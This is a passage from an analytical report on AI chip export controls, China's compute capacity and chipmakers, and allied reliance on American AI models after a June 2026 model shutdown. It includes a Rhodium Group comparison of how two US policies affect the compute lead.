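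Better training methods weaken controls on chips, though less than they weaken thresholds for models. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a typical rate in large training runs, would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. The 759 H200s that a Chinese company can rent from one operator abroad without triggering the November rule would need more than ten years. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 operations, the same chips would need about one year.

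If the chips at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is an optimistic assumption, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. China therefore has enough computing power for a training run of the size Anthropic described, but not enough to run many experiments at once while also serving customers. Developers use those experiments to find the methods that make a run of that size worthwhile. The shortage makes these methods more valuable, and chip controls don't prevent their theft.

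### Revenue and markets

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to nothing. He had earlier estimated the opportunity in China at about $50 billion a year, nearly three times the $17 billion in revenue that Nvidia earned there in the year to January 2025. If China had kept its 13 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia would have earned at least $26 billion there the following year.

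Even that overstates Nvidia's loss as long as other customers buy almost everything it makes. The larger danger is that its Chinese customers will have become used to other suppliers' chips by the time the global chip shortage ends.

Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly from a very small base. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million). Two younger rivals, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed in Shanghai that December, and their shares rose severalfold on the first day of trading. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If each chip is counted as half an H100, they would match the computing power of the site that Cottier and Bye studied.

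The Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaflops of computing power by 2030. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it is equivalent to about 10 million H100s. The output of the American company Nvidia in 2026 alone is probably larger, at 6 million chips, most of them more than twice as fast as an H100.

Hart also writes that export controls have led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even when they can get a licence. But the buyers' prices and orders suggest that they still wanted Nvidia's chips and that Chinese officials held back the purchases. The current demand for Cambricon's and Huawei's chips therefore comes partly from government protection, and some of it could disappear if the government changed its policy.

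Open-weight models let Chinese developers reach foreign customers without many chips of their own, because the customers or their cloud companies supply the servers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money from this, while American developers lose customers to free Chinese models.

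Export controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their model weights. A laboratory with barely enough chips to serve its customers at home loses little by letting foreigners run its models themselves. But Chinese developers had other reasons to publish, such as attracting engineers and winning the trust of foreign users. Meta also published its weights before any of them did, though it had all the chips it wanted. Because they publish their weights, Chinese developers earn little from foreign users, which leaves them less to spend on chips.

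### Trust after the June shutdown

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no claim under their contracts. There is little public evidence of what they did next, and no public count of how many foreign customers left Anthropic or signed up with a second supplier.

Switching to another American developer would not have removed the risk for customers, because all American developers are subject to the same export law. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A customer that wants protection from Washington needs a model it can run itself, or one from a developer outside the United States, such as France's Mistral.

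Allied governments were already spending on their own AI capacity before the June order. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres in February 2025, and Britain set up a unit for "sovereign AI" the same year. The order strengthened the case for these programmes.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, consider how much independence is feasible for smaller states. They start with cyber defence, where losing access to AI models may matter most. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on it. Defenders will want models at least as good as the attackers'. But most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as old software and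 default passwords, so a country that lost access now would be in less danger than these results suggest.

Researchers conclude that almost no one can train models at the pace of the leaders. The cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so a government that could pay for one today would need between 8 and 43 times as much to pay for a leading model in three years. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models.

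Running a model is much cheaper. One copy of Kimi K3 fits on three servers with eight H200s each. Such servers sold for about $300,000 each in China in late 2025, so at that price a government could buy the hardware for one copy for about $1 million. It would need many more copies for a whole civil service, plus electricity and skilled staff, but even a small country can afford that.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that states run models on their own infrastructure, keep open-weight models as a backup, negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, train specialists and fix ordinary security weaknesses.

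The guarantees are the hardest to rely on. The June order made no exception for allies, and a promise from Anthropic could not have overridden it. A promise from the US government would be more useful, especially if it required notice, since even two weeks would let a hospital or power company switch to another system. But the government may not keep such a promise if it believes it faces an emergency.

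Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models, the backup option, are both more capable and more vulnerable to political decisions than people commonly assume. The best ones are Chinese, and Beijing could block new releases by changing its export licences. Washington could press its allies not to use them. The chips to run them mostly come from Nvidia, so the United States could also block sales of the next generation. But neither government can easily take back a model already running on a server in Lisbon, which may be enough for a country mainly worried about a sudden shutdown.

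### Time gained and substitution

Rhodium Group describes two camps in Washington. Anthropic and many of those who favour strict controls expect AI systems to begin building their successors soon. They think a lead of a few months could then become decisive, which would make the controls valuable even if they only delay China. Anthropic also argues that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Huang and others expect more gradual progress, so they worry more that the controls will speed up China's move to its own chips.

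The firm modelled how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the US government blocks chip smuggling, ends H200 sales to China and enforces its limits on renting chips.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
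|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy gives the United States a larger lead in both columns. But comparing the policies within a column assumes that American policy does not affect how fast China's chip production grows, and the two camps disagree about that. If strict controls cause the fast growth and loose ones would have prevented it, the right comparison is between the lower right and upper left cells, which both show a fivefold lead. The strict policy would still give a larger lead in the meantime, since the firm expects it to double the gap to twelve times in 2027.

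The evidence so far suggests that the controls have both delayed Chinese AI developers and sped up China's replacement of foreign chips, and that the delay is the larger effect. Chinese developers say they are short of chips, and Huawei cannot make nearly enough. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 controls. It created a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei began its current effort in earnest after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. The later controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers but denied them machines and memory, which limits how many customers they can supply.

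If Huawei's production rises well above Somala and Bye's forecast after the restrictions of November 2026, that would support Huang's argument. Chinese companies' purchases would be stronger evidence. If Beijing let them import H200s freely and they still chose Huawei, their switch to Chinese chips would be real and probably lasting. Chinese chips would have been a stopgap if the companies quickly returned to Nvidia.

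Comparing Chinese developers could help to separate the effect of chips from that of distillation. Some rented many chips abroad before November, while others relied more on Huawei's chips or on training with answers from American models. If the companies that rented the most chips fall furthest behind in 2027, a shortage of computing power held them back. If those that distilled the most fall furthest behind, the American developers' own safeguards had more effect than the export controls.
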